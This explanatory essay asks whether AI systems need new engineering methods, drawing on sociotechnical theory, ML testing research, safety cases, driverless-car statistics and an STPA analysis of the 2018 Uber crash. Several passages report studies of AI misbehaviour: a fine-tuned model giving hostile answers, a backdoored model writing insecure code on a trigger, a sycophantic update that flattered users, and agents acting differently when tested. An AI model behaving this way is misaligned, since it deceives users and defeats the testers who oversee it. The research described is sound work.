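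In July 2026 Narayanan restated the position to machine-learning researchers in Seoul. Narayanan (2026) argued in *What will be left for us to work on?* that the framework is correct "unless and until" some discontinuity makes AI's future effects unlike its past ones, such as AI systems beginning to improve themselves. He compared the future knowledge worker to a crane operator, who lets the machine do the lifting and stays in control. He also said that keeping people in control will take hard political work, and that a world in which AI systems own and run companies would be a catastrophe even if they behaved well.

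The claim that AI is a tool is therefore partly a demand that people keep it one. If people must work hard to keep AI a tool and stop it from running the system, that work is part of the design problem. Designers of earlier tools, such as cranes, did not have to do this work.

In the same talk, Narayanan made a more technical concession about the reliability of AI agents. An agent that is right 70 per cent of the time may always succeed on 70 per cent of its tasks, or it may fail unpredictably on any task with a probability of 30 per cent. A company can use the first agent by giving it only the tasks it can do. The second is nearly useless for unsupervised work, and the benchmarks that Narayanan's team examined did not distinguish between the two. The team measured models that three leading companies had released over about two years. Accuracy had risen sharply, but reliability, which includes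 this kind of consistency, had risen by only five or ten percentage points. Narayanan concluded that, for now, an agent can have any two of three properties, but not all three: it can be general-purpose, do high-stakes work, and run without a person. Traditional software such as an autopilot does high-stakes work automatically because engineers built it for one purpose. Narayanan hopes that the limit will ease as reliability improves, but until it does, an organisation's engineers will not know how to supply a component with all three properties.

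## What is the argument that AI is a new kind of component?

The definition by Kroes and colleagues covers artefacts, people and institutions. In 2020 one of them, the Delft philosopher Ibo van de Poel, argued that for systems containing AI it should include two more building blocks: artificial agents, and the technical norms that regulate them. The reason, according to *A sociotechnical system perspective on AI* (Kudina and van de Poel, 2024), is that older systems learn and adapt only through the people in them, whereas in a system with AI some of the technical parts learn too.

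Norvig challenged his critics to name a problem that only AI systems have. On this account, they at least have a part that no other system has, and the old methods might not work on it because it is neither an ordinary thing nor a person. Engineers specify and test things, while managers and lawmakers govern people with rules and penalties.

### Neither a tyre nor a pilot

*AI, Control and Unintended Consequences* (van de Poel, 2023) lists three properties that make something an artificial agent, none of which a tyre has. An artificial agent is autonomous, so it can change its own behaviour without human interference. It is interactive, so it picks up signals from its surroundings and affects those surroundings in return. Together, these two properties make it adaptive, because it can change how it works in response to those signals.

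An air-traffic controller has all three, but she also has intentions, which van de Poel thinks artificial agents will lack for the foreseeable future. She can step outside her role and decide that her instructions are wrong. Designers can also try to build a value such as safety into a program, because a program, unlike a controller, is designed.

For van de Poel, a thing embodies a value if its designers made it for that value and using it properly promotes the value because of how they designed it. A sea dike embodies safety, but a badly made pacemaker does not embody well-being, even though its designers meant it to. An artificial agent may embody a value at first and later adapt in a way that no longer serves it, which van de Poel calls "disembodying" the value.

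Technical norms guide the behavior of artificial agents much as institutions guide the behavior of people. A Dutch driver keeps to the right because she knows that others expect it and that the police may fine her. A program doesn't understand such expectations, so someone has to turn the rule into code. Designers can write these norms in advance or build agents that learn norms from their surroundings and from one another. In principle, designers can write a norm that the agents will always follow, which lawmakers can't do for drivers.

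### A street that trades electricity

Kudina and van de Poel mention that AI could add real-time energy trading to the power system, along with new vulnerabilities. On a street of 100 houses, for example, each house could have a battery and a program that trades electricity for the household.

| Building block | What fills it on this street |
|---|---|
| Technical artefacts | Cables, batteries, meters and a shared transformer |
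| Human agents | Residents, and engineers in the grid company's control room |
| Institutions | Supply contracts, market law and rules about who pays for a blackout |
| Artificial agents | The trading programs, which learn when to buy and sell |
| Technical norms | Limits in the trading platform's code on which orders it accepts |

Each battery can charge at 5 kilowatts, but the transformer has only 400 kilowatts to spare for all of them. The contract therefore limits each household to 4 kilowatts at night, with a fine of two euros for going over. A resident who sets her charger by hand will probably comply, to avoid the fine or because she does not want to black out her neighbours.

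The contract has no effect on the program until an engineer puts it into a form the program can use. If she enters the fine as a cost, the program will charge at full power on any night when that earns more than two euros extra. On such a night the street would draw 500 kilowatts and overload the transformer.

She could instead have the platform refuse any order that would take the street's demand above 400 kilowatts. This is a technical norm, and the programs cannot pay to exceed it. But on a freezing night a refusal could leave an ill person without heating, so she has to decide whether the limit has exceptions and who may grant them.

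Another design question is how far the artificial agents may change. Suppose the grid company wants the batteries to even out demand, but the programs learn from the profit they make. In a small local market, a program might learn that holding back stored power in the early evening pushes up the price. It would then be working against the scheme's purpose, though no part had broken and nobody had told it to. Someone has to choose what the program learns from, what it may change about itself, who watches it and how to restore an earlier version.

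The boundary between institutions and technical norms has become less clear since 2020. Companies now instruct AI systems in ordinary language, so a trading agent built on a language model could receive the same contract that the residents signed. The agent might apply the contract sensibly without anyone translating it into code, but written instructions may only make orders above the limit rare, whereas the platform's code blocks them all.

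### Do new building blocks mean deeper change?

Kudina and van de Poel also conclude that if AI adds fundamental building blocks, it "will transform existing sociotechnical systems in a more fundamental way" than other innovations do. They point to social media, which has already disrupted democracy, and to ChatGPT, which is disrupting writing and education.

The condition comes from the 2020 account and holds only if that account is right. Even if the condition is true, the conclusion does not follow, because how deeply an innovation changes a system seems to depend more on what it does there than on whether it needs a new category. The shipping container was an ordinary artefact, a metal box, but it transformed ports and the work of dockers. A spam filter that learns from its user's corrections counts as an artificial agent, but it left the rest of the email system much as it was.

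A narrower version of the inference is easier to defend. Some institutions assume that a person fills a certain role, and they may stop working when a program fills it instead. For example, if the law punishes traders who intend to rig prices, and a program drives up the price of electricity without anyone intending it, there may be nobody to punish.

Even then, the institution may need less change than it seems. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) argues that courts can treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for particular legal purposes without granting it personhood, consciousness or moral standing. The paper applies this argument to wrongful-death claims against a chatbot provider. If courts did this, the electricity market could keep its rule about intent, whether or not the program has a mind. The law would still have changed, but by extending its existing concept of intent.

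### Harder to control

In his 2023 chapter, van de Poel argues that AI systems are more prone to unintended consequences than traditional socio-technical systems and harder to control. He distinguishes three causes of unintended consequences: carelessness, ignorance that no reasonable amount of care would have removed, and indeterminacy, which means that the outcome still depends on future events and choices. He argues that designing AI for values such as fairness mainly reduces carelessness, while AI's ability to adapt increases ignorance and indeterminacy.

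He grants that traditional systems also develop in unplanned ways, and claims only that AI systems are more likely to do so. By itself, that claim implies a difference only in the degree of difficulty.

The argument applies to fewer AI systems than its wording suggests. Van de Poel defines AI broadly enough to include the rule-based programs of the 1950s and 1960s, many of which did not change after they were written. Many current products do not adapt during use either. For example, a hospital may buy a diagnostic model that stays fixed until the vendor issues a new version. The problems with Epic's sepsis tool came from what it had learned before any hospital used it. A fixed model can therefore be hard to specify and predict without being adaptive in van de Poel's sense.

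Some researchers hope to control adaptive systems by building moral reasoning into them, an approach called machine ethics. Van de Poel rejects it for two reasons. First, nobody is close to building such a capacity, partly because we don't fully understand human moral capacities. Second, ignorance and indeterminacy would remain even if someone succeeded. Building in moral reasoning might even add to the unintended consequences, because attempts to control surroundings more closely tend to produce the complex, tightly coupled systems that Perrow warned about.

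He proposes "meta-values" instead, which govern how an AI system may change over time. His main examples are reversibility, adaptability, transparency and accountability. A system might save versions of itself so that people could return to an earlier one. People would also need to be able to find out how and why it had changed, which is different from explaining a single decision. He would leave fairness and the avoidance of harm for designers to handle in each system, because what those values require varies with context and changes over time.

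If the programs on the trading street learned to hold back power, reversibility would let the grid company restore last month's versions. Van de Poel compares this to the way people already reverse software updates, so the remedy carries over from ordinary computing. He acknowledges that it reverses the system's development but not everything the system has caused. By the time the company acts, residents may have bought larger batteries and rival programs may have learned new strategies, so the restored versions would enter a different market.

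Van de Poel also wants designers to fix the meta-values so that the system cannot change them as it adapts. But people make mistakes when they write such constraints, and somebody must be able to correct them. He says that systems should stay open to deliberate human intervention, even at some risk of misuse. It would therefore make sense to let authorised people, but not the program, change the constraints. Someone would then have to decide whom to authorise, and his argument does not show that people will use the power well or in time. He presents the meta-values as candidates, reports no trial of them, and calls for responsible experiments with AI in society.

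### Who disappears when machines are called autonomous?

Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio, who study the ethics of computing, think that talk of autonomous machines misleads people. In *Reframing AI Discourse* (2017), they use the term "sociotechnical blindness" for the failure to notice the people who design AI systems, pay for them, decide where to use them and keep them running.

To illustrate what "autonomous" means for a machine, they describe a program that buys shares in the best company available. If two companies tie, one version asks its user to choose, while another picks alphabetically or at random. The second version is more autonomous, but only because its designers decided in advance how it would break ties. Its choice may surprise the user, who doesn't know the rule or the data, but the program has no will of its own.

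Johnson and Verdicchio add that designers set the limits of such surprises. A Roomba robot vacuum may take an unexpected path across the carpet, but it will not climb the wall, because it lacks the parts. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned racial slurs from Twitter users and repeated them, but it did not learn to use internet banking.

These limits are less reassuring when the machine has general-purpose tools. If a program can run any command on an internet-connected computer, its designers have still set a limit, but one too wide to help them much in predicting what the program will do. Johnson and Verdicchio also describe AI research as the design of artefacts that reach a goal without a programmer fully specifying their course of action. An engineer who has to approve such an artefact for use might worry most about this incomplete specification, even if she has never thought the artefact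 had free will.

Johnson and Verdicchio's warning about hidden people applies more to loose talk about AI than to van de Poel, who keeps human agents as a separate building block and denies that artificial agents are moral agents. Still, they show that his separate category for artificial agents is not the only way to describe the facts. *AI, agency and responsibility* (Johnson and Verdicchio, 2019) discusses the Volkswagen software that cheated emissions tests. It credits the software with causal agency because the software was essential to the fraud, but attributes intentional agency only to the people involved. On this description, software can play a large causal role in a system without being a new kind of component.

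Timaite and Castelle (2025) go further in *Agents Without Agency*. Drawing on anthropology and sociology, they argue that agency is a status people attribute to one another and to machines in social interactions, and that an observer cannot locate or measure it inside a model. They see a commercial motive for calling AI models agents, since the label can shift blame from the company to an opaque network. That is a good reason to be suspicious of the word, but the design problem on the trading street remains, because the programs would learn to hold back power whatever they were called.

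### Can designers put values into a system?

In a later paper, Johnson and Verdicchio argue against the idea that designers can embed values in AI. They say that values are what people consider important, and that people attribute them to a technology based on its effects. Technology and society shape each other, which scholars call co-production, so the meaning of a value can change as the technology changes.

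In one of their examples, researchers placed an advertisement for science and engineering jobs on a social network. It was worded to be gender-neutral, but fewer women than men saw it. The network sold each advertising slot by auction, and young women cost more to reach because companies selling consumer goods competed for their attention. The algorithm kept costs down, as its designers intended. Nobody would have found the bias by reading the code alone, because it came from the code together with other advertisers' bidding.

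They support this with the example of Iron Dome, the Israeli system that shoots down incoming rockets. Suppose its designers built it to protect Israeli lives, and it does so until Hamas finds a tactic that gets rockets through. The code hasn't changed, so it would be odd to say that the system used to contain the value of protecting Israeli lives and no longer does.

Van de Poel's partial reply is to distinguish the values designers intend, the values a system embodies and the values it realises in use. The job advertisement was unfair in use, though nobody had designed it to be. He thinks designers have a duty to redesign a system when such results keep recurring. For Iron Dome, he could say that a system embodies a value only under normal circumstances, and that a new tactic changes the circumstances. That answer is consistent, but it depends heavily on what counts as "normal" when an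 opponent is trying to create abnormal conditions.

By 2024 van de Poel had moved closer to his critics. He and Kudina accept that how people use technology helps to create the values they judge it by, and that any attempt to improve an AI system has to take this into account. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute, summarising work on how values change, gives two examples: sustainability was not yet a major value when engineers designed today's energy systems, and people began to demand explainability because machine learning was opaque.

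The co-production critique weakens any claim that a design office can certify a system as fair by inspecting the program. But its supporters apply it to technology in general, so it does not help show that AI is a new kind of component. If anything, it supports Norvig, because both place the difficulty in the relation between tools and the society that uses them.

### Thermostats, test pilots and guide dogs

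Another objection is that machines have adjusted themselves for a long time. A thermostat, for example, turns on the heating by itself when the temperature falls below 20 degrees. Van de Poel can answer that an ordinary thermostat never changes that rule, while an artificial agent can change the rule it follows.

Adaptive controllers, which engineers were building by the 1950s, are a counterexample to that answer. In the 1960s, one of the United States' X-15 rocket planes had a control system that adjusted its own sensitivity as flying conditions changed. The system was autonomous, interactive and adaptive, but it was not AI in any usual sense. In November 1967 the plane went into a steep dive. The control system began to oscillate, which stopped it from lowering its sensitivity as the air grew denser. The plane broke up, killing the pilot, Michael Adams.

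Control engineers later worked out conditions under which certain adaptive controllers stay stable. They could do this because such a controller typically adjusts a few numbers in an equation that its designers wrote, so the designers can describe everything it might become. Designers of a trading program with a large neural network have no comparable description. If AI breaks an assumption here, it is that designers can state in advance the range within which a part will change. Van de Poel's three properties put the X-15's controller and the trading program in the same category despite this difference.

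Deciding which components count as agents is also a problem. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026), a working paper, distinguishes several kinds and levels of agency and argues that AI systems with agency create distinctive forms of risk. If agency comes in levels, the term "artificial agent" covers components that need very different amounts of care, and a designer learns little from the label alone.

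A new category in a description also does not have to mean a new difficulty in design. Guide dogs and police horses fit badly into the original list of artefacts, people and institutions. A guide dog learns from its surroundings and does a responsible job in traffic, but it cannot read the highway code or be deterred by a fine. Societies manage guide dogs through selection, training, tests and laws that hold owners liable, and they did not have to rethink the design of transport systems to include them.

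The comparison also shows that the old remedies depend on people having time to get to know a component and on the next one having similar abilities. A trainer works with one dog for months and knows roughly what the next dog can do because it is the same species. But a company can copy a trading program into thousands of homes overnight, then replace it the following month with a version whose abilities differ in ways the company hasn't yet discovered.

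## Can a learned component be specified and tested like any other?

A grid company that replaces its trading programs every month has to decide each time whether the new version is fit to use. Engineers have a routine for deciding this about ordinary parts. They write a specification that states what the part must do, in terms precise enough to check. They trace each requirement to the piece of the design that should meet it, inspect that piece and test the finished part. Then they freeze the design, so that the part in service is the one they approved.

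The routine works well for an airbag. Carmakers test curtain airbags for inflation time and fill capacity at a range of temperatures, and then in laboratory crashes (Kalra and Paddock, *Driving to Safety*, RAND Corporation, 2016). Suppose the specification requires the bag to fill within 30 milliseconds. An engineer can identify the gas generator responsible, calculate how fast it burns in the cold, and check the calculation by testing it in a freezer. If the bag fills too slowly, she can replace the generator without affecting the brakes.

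### A specification made of examples

Nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of pixels, so engineers can't specify camera software that recognises pedestrians the way they specify other components. They train it on labelled pictures instead. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, a 2015 paper by Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google, says that machine learning is required "in exactly those cases" where programmers cannot express the desired behaviour without relying on outside data.

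The carmaker can still demand a score, for instance that the detector find 99.9 per cent of the pedestrians in a set of test pictures. Anyone can check whether it does, but the score doesn't specify which pedestrians the detector may miss. The detector would meet its specification even if most of the pedestrians it missed were wheelchair users.

Learned components cause more trouble for tracing and inspection. A year after his essay, Norvig's *Verification and Validation of AI Software* compared two ways to write a spelling corrector. The conventional version took more than 2,000 lines of code for each language, while the learned version took 21 lines and a large file of text. An inspector can read all 21 lines in a few minutes and still not know how the program will correct a given word, because that depends on how often words occur in the text. A large neural network has billions of learned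 numbers in place of the word counts, and an inspector cannot trace a function such as detecting a child behind a parked car to any single one of them.

The carmaker can still require the car as a whole to stop for pedestrians, but it cannot break that requirement down into smaller ones that an inspector could check inside the detector.

### Changing anything changes everything

It is also hard to confine a change to one part of a learned component. Sculley and colleagues observed that changing, adding or removing one input could alter how much weight a model gave all the others. Adjusting a training setting could have the same effect. They called this the CACE principle, for "Changing Anything Changes Everything". Inside such a model, engineers can't count on the near-decomposability that lets them divide up other large systems.

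A model may even come to depend on an error in another component. Suppose a hospital's blood analyser reads potassium 0.3 units too high. If the true danger level is 5.5, a model trained on the analyser's readings learns to raise the alarm at 5.8. When a technician corrects the analyser, the model begins to miss patients between 5.5 and 5.8. Sculley and colleagues warned about silent corrections of this kind. They suggested keeping a frozen version of an input until someone has fully checked the new one, although the frozen version can become outdated and somebody has to maintain both.

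Conventional systems have also failed because of interactions that nobody planned. Norvig's talk listed non-modularity among the challenges of machine learning, but it also included a slide on the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft with no learned components that NASA lost in December 1999. The most likely explanation is that the jolt of the landing legs unfolding registered as contact with the ground, so the software shut off the engines about 40 metres up. But once investigators suspected this, they could find the code responsible, and a small correction would have prevented the crash.

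A language model contains no such lines to correct. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) further trained GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, on 6,000 examples of answers containing insecure code, with no mention of the security holes. The retrained model gave hostile answers to some questions unrelated to code, such as that AI should enslave humans. It did so about 20 per cent of the time on a selected set of questions, while the original model never did. The effect did not appear when the requests in the training examples said that the insecure code was for a computer security class. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-4o, but companies still adapt newer models through further training.

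### Fifty models with the same score

Engineers often trust a part because of the process that made it. A second airbag from the same production line should behave like the first. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) examines whether models trained by the same process also behave alike.

Researchers trained ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, 50 times on the same pictures, changing only the random seed, which sets the arbitrary numbers a model starts from. On the standard test, the models averaged 75.9 per cent accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, so an acceptance test could hardly have distinguished them. On heavily pixelated versions of the test pictures, average accuracy fell to 19.7 per cent and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A model's score on the standard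 test did not reliably predict its score on the pixelated pictures.

The pixelated pictures are an extreme case, because no clinic or carmaker would use a classifier that is right a fifth of the time. But any two of the models also gave different answers for about 16 per cent of the ordinary pictures in the standard test set, even though their overall scores were almost the same.

This can happen because many sets of learned numbers can fit the training data about equally well, just as 3 and 7 fit x + y = 10 as well as 6 and 4 do. The seed affects which set training produces. D'Amour and colleagues call such a training process underspecified. The fault in Epic's sepsis tool came instead from the training data, so retraining the tool on the same data would probably have reproduced it, whereas an underspecified process can produce different weaknesses each time.

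The researchers found a similar pattern in software that detects diabetic eye disease. Ten versions, again differing only in their seeds, varied more in performance on pictures from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the standard test. There were only 287 pictures from the new camera, compared with 3,712 in the standard test, but a statistical check suggested that the small sample did not explain all of the extra variation.

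Larger models had the same problem. The scores of one that averaged 86.2 per cent on the standard test varied almost twenty times as much between training runs on low-contrast pictures as on that test. Repeating the experiment with today's largest models would mean paying to train them dozens of times, so recent evidence is less direct. Betley and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4o to write insecure code only when a trigger appeared in the request. Its answers seemed normal unless the trigger was present, in which case the hostile answers returned. Two recent models can therefore look alike in a test and differ in use, though here the researchers created the difference on purpose.

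D'Amour and colleagues recommend stress tests designed for the particular use, such as trying an eye model on the cameras a clinic owns. This is an old method, and it works for the conditions that testers think of. Unlike bolts, copies of a finished model are identical, so a hospital chain doesn't need to test a sample of them. But testers have to repeat the tests after each retraining, and they have to allow for AI agents that behave differently when they detect a test.

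### Updates after approval

A test result applies to the version of the model that the testers used. Many organisations rent a model that runs on its developer's computers, and the developer can change it. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and users soon noticed that it flattered them and endorsed bad ideas. The company began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI reported in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that its evaluations and a trial with a small number of users had looked good. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but the company did not use a specific test for flattery when deciding on the release. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. OpenAI's early view was that together they might have made the model sycophantic, which is consistent with the CACE principle.

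Suppliers of conventional software also send out bad updates. In July 2024, an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including many at hospitals and airlines. That failure was obvious. But if an update makes a hospital's AI diagnostic assistant agree with doctors slightly more often, the hospital may not notice, and the supplier may not notice either and so give no warning.

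Uncontrolled updates are common in AI products, but using AI doesn't require accepting them. A buyer can avoid much of the problem by contracting for a fixed version, or by downloading a model and running it on its own computers, and for high-stakes work it probably should. It then has to do without later improvements, and eventually without the supplier's support.

### How far can testing go alone?

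If nobody can usefully inspect a component, more testing might seem to be the answer. Kalra and Paddock calculated how much it would take for driverless cars. In 2013, American roads saw 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles driven, a rate of F = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ per mile. A car with that rate has a probability of (1 − F)ⁿ of covering n miles without a death. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a car is safer than this, testers need enough miles to bring that probability down to 5 per cent:

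(1 − F)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − F) ≈ 3/F ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need to drive for about twelve and a half years without a death. Showing that a car is ten times safer would take ten times the distance. Measuring a death rate of this size to within 20 per cent would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet, and roughly 96 people would die in that time.

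In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, Jones (2025) calls the figure of 400 years "just silly". He points out that 100,000 cars driving an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover the distance in 14 years. He is right that assuming a small fleet makes the task look harder than it is. Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. According to Waymo's own analysis, its cars had 95 per cent fewer crashes involving serious injury or worse than human drivers would have had.

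But Waymo could cover that distance only by putting the cars on public roads, which exposed the public to the risk before the evidence existed. The RAND calculation also assumes one unchanging car and no deaths, while Waymo's total spans years of software changes and counts every mile, whether or not anyone died.

The limit on testing is older than driverless cars. Lorenzo Strigini, the software reliability researcher Jones was replying to, recalled making a similar argument about airliners with Bev Littlewood in 1993. Their example was a claim of less than one accident per billion flight hours. By the formula above, supporting that claim through testing alone would take about three billion hours without an accident, or some 340,000 years for a single aircraft. Test flights before certification added almost nothing to such a claim, so confidence had to come from the design and from how engineers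 had checked it. Littlewood and Strigini did not think this evidence made the claim plausible either.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, calculated how many miles of testing can be replaced by confidence in a design held before testing begins. They assume the most pessimistic beliefs that fit what an assessor can justify. In their example, the car is then either a hundred times safer than human drivers, as its developers intended, or very slightly less safe.

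An assessor who is 90 per cent confident that the developers succeeded has odds of 9 to 1 in favour of the safe car. She wants to reach 95 per cent, or 19 to 1, so the driving has to multiply her odds by about 2.1. For an assessor who starts at 10 per cent, it has to multiply his odds by 171. The distance required grows with the logarithm of that factor, so she needs about 0.75/F miles and he needs about 5.2/F.

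| Belief before the driving starts | Miles needed without a death |
|---|---|
| None considered (the RAND method) | 275 million |
| 90% confident that the design goal was met | 69 million |
| 10% confident that the design goal was met | 476 million |
| New version of a car with 69 million deathless miles, 99% confident that it is no worse | 19 million more |
| The same, 80% confident that it is no worse | 170 million more |

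Zhao and colleagues suggest one way to justify the 90 per cent. A simpler safety system without machine learning could monitor the learned software and stop the car when necessary, and engineers could verify that system by established methods. Without such a system or a useful way to inspect the learned part, an assessor has much less reason for confidence and might need about seven times the distance.

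The rows for a new version are more troubling, because an assessor who is only 80 per cent sure that the new version is no worse needs 170 million more miles, well over twice what the original needed. An engineer who replaces an airbag's gas generator with an identical one can be nearly certain that the airbag is no worse. She has less reason to be certain after retraining a neural network, because the change may have affected behaviour that she did not mean to touch. Earlier evidence also counts for less when a vehicle moves to a new place. In a numerical example in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026), 1,000 earlier tests without a failure replaced only about 120 new ones after a vehicle moved to somewhere with fewer adverse situations.

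Even counting failures can be difficult. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes a monitor that either lets a car continue or intervenes. If the monitor brakes and nobody is hurt, the braking may still have been unnecessary, so someone has to reconstruct what would have happened without it. A log may also record that the monitor was wrong without showing whether it braked needlessly or failed to brake. Salako and Muhammad found that assessors who try to use such a log cautiously can still reach dangerously optimistic conclusions.

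### Six problems for a safety case

Safety engineers often bring their evidence together in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The traditional kind divides a claim about the whole system into claims about its parts, and supports those with design checks and test results. Once engineers have validated the system, the argument largely stands until the design changes. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, argue from a review of 112 studies that this logic is insufficient on its own for AI. They name six features that cause trouble:

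- Developers discover some capabilities only after training, or once people use the system.
- Evaluators often have no settled right answers, so they ask whether the AI is at least as good as whatever it replaces.
- Suppliers may update a model outside the owner's control.
- Regulators and developers rely on numerical thresholds, such as the computing power used in training, that can be incomplete or inconsistent.
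- Capabilities appear that no requirement called for.
- A model's behaviour depends heavily on its instructions, its tools and the information supplied to it.

These features don't all support the claim that AI is different equally well. Thresholds are a choice about how to regulate. A lack of right answers is familiar wherever people exercise judgement, as when a panel ranks bids for a government contract. The features concerning capabilities are more serious, because engineers can't trace a behaviour to a requirement that nobody wrote. A hospital may buy a model to summarise patients' notes and later find that patients can persuade it to recommend drug doses. The last feature extends Sculley's entanglement to the model's surroundings, because a clerk who rewrites the instructions may change how the whole system behaves.

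Lee and colleagues acknowledge that traditional safety cases already deal with probabilities, human operators and gradual change. In their view, AI shifts much of the uncertainty to after the design is finished. They would keep safety cases but update the claims and evidence as the system evolves, and they illustrate this with an AI tool that evaluates government tenders. The example shows how to write such a case, but showing that these cases identify the safe systems would require a record of systems in use.

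### Were the older parts ever fully specified?

Human operators never had complete specifications, and defenders of Norvig's position can add that large software systems did not either. Sculley and colleagues themselves cite Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because obsolete code behaved unexpectedly. Knight's system was conventional software, and it too could do something its owners had not asked for.

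The reply answers the complaint about specifications well, and the airliner example shows that AI did not create the limit on testing. The reply is weaker on repairs. A programmer can find obsolete code, delete it and read what remains. If a detector misses wheelchair users, its developers can train it on more pictures of them, but they then have to check everything else it does. The old routine depends on engineers usually being able to work out what a repair will affect. Sometimes they can't do this with conventional software, but with a large learned model they can never safely assume that they can.

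Human operators are a closer precedent, since nobody can see inside a controller's head. Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan suggested something like this in the same 2015 collection as Norvig's essay, according to extracts selected by MIRI, an AI research institute, in *Edge.org contributors discuss the future of AI*. They accepted that people might never be able to follow these programs step by step, and suggested that people might instead learn to deal with them as one intelligent being deals with another, by developing a sense of when to trust them.

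Driving tests show how much experience that requires. An examiner watches a learner for perhaps forty minutes, which by the RAND formula proves almost nothing about fatal crashes. A licence still makes sense because a century of experience has shown roughly how people who pass go on to drive. In Zhao and colleagues' terms, the examiner begins with strong confidence based on other drivers.

Developers of driverless cars may be able to build up something similar. Waymo's record is useful evidence about its next version if that version is enough like the current one, and the company can keep the versions alike by changing the software gradually. A hospital that rents a general-purpose model cannot check the model's design the way engineers can check an airbag's, and it may not keep one version long enough to build such a record.

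## Do established safety-engineering methods still work when a system contains AI?

Engineers who cannot see inside a learned pedestrian detector can still ask what the rest of the car will do when the detector is wrong. Safety engineers have long asked the same question about pilots, valves and conventional software. Engineers in aviation, rail, defence and the car industry use Nancy Leveson's System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to answer it. STPA looks for dangerous commands and missing feedback across a whole system, so an analyst can begin without knowing how every part works.

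### What software had already broken

In older methods of hazard analysis, an engineer estimates how often each part fails and then combines the figures. If a pump and its backup each fail to start once in 1,000 attempts, both should fail together about once in a million attempts. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) says such calculations work only if the parts operate independently, behave in the whole system as they do when tested alone, and have no feedback loops between them. Their failures must also follow a statistical pattern, as failures from corrosion do.

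Software doesn't corrode, but it can cause trouble by doing exactly what its designers asked. Leveson and Thomas give the example of rental cars on the ferries of Washington State. The rental company had installed an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with its engine off. Cars on a ferry move with their engines off, so the device disabled the rental cars even though no part of them had failed. Nobody could drive them away when the ferry docked, and the ferry service stopped until enough tow trucks arrived.

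The older calculations therefore failed even for a simple electronic device, and engineers needed a different method before learned components became common. If STPA also works for systems with AI, then AI has made a known difficulty larger but does not require a new method.

Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison, STPA found all the causes the older methods found and many more, at lower cost. They developed and teach the method, so independent comparisons would be more convincing. Finding more possible causes also helps only if someone acts on them.

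### Four steps and a fatal crash

On 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber employee, called the vehicle operator, sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents without assigning blame, used the car's data to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash.

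According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. Over the next four seconds, the software switched several times between classifying her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. At each switch it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not work out that she was crossing the road. It registered an imminent collision only 1.2 seconds before the impact. It then held back the brakes for one second, as its designers intended, before sounding an alarm and planning a gradual slowdown. The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles an hour.

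An STPA analysis begins by defining losses and hazards. A loss is an outcome that stakeholders find unacceptable, such as a death on the road. A hazard is a state of the system that leads to a loss under the worst surrounding conditions, such as a car being too close to a pedestrian to stop in time. A detector misclassifying a pedestrian is a possible cause of that hazard. Leveson and Thomas advise analysts to leave causes out at this stage, because naming one part too early makes it easy to overlook the others.

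The analyst then turns each hazard into a constraint. The car must keep a safe distance from people, and if it fails to, it must reduce the harm as much as it can. Uber's design violated the second constraint even before the car was driven, because the software would brake hard if that could prevent a collision, but not if it could only make the collision less severe.

Someone has to decide which losses a system should prevent. Management, regulators or customers may do so, but nobody consulted the pedestrians in Tempe. Dobbe, Krendl Gilbert and Mintz (2021) argue in *Hard choices in artificial intelligence* that mathematics alone cannot settle what counts as safe, and that developers need channels through which the people affected can help set the criteria. They say this concern is not new and applies to every technological system, so the problem predates AI.

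The second step is to draw the control structure, which shows who or what gives commands and what feedback comes back. In Tempe it ran from the software up to the state:

- The perception software reported objects and their likely paths to the planning software, which commanded the brakes and steering.
- The operator could take over at any time. She had to rely on her own view of the road, since the alarm came only when the software gave up on avoiding a collision.
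- Uber's supervisors directed the operator through training and rules, including a ban on using phones. A camera facing her recorded whether she obeyed.
- Uber's managers decided how the software would brake and how many people would ride in each car. They had no safety division to tell them what those decisions risked.
- Arizona allowed the tests without requiring an application. The federal road safety agency asked developers for a safety report, but they did not have to send one.

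Every controller in such a diagram acts on a representation of what it controls, which engineers call its process model. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) gives the example of a spacecraft that crashes because its computer's process model wrongly indicates that it has landed, which is probably how the Mars Polar Lander was lost. People have process models too. Uber's rules required operators to watch the road, so its managers could believe that operators were doing so.

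In the third step, the analyst considers four ways each command could be unsafe. The Tempe crash provides examples of all four.

| How a command can be unsafe | Example from Tempe |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives a command that safety requires. | The planning software did not order emergency braking, because braking within its limits could no longer prevent the collision. |
| Giving the command creates the hazard. | Switching on the self-driving system switched off Volvo's own automatic emergency braking. |
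| The command comes too early or too late. | The operator began to steer 0.02 seconds before the impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it. |
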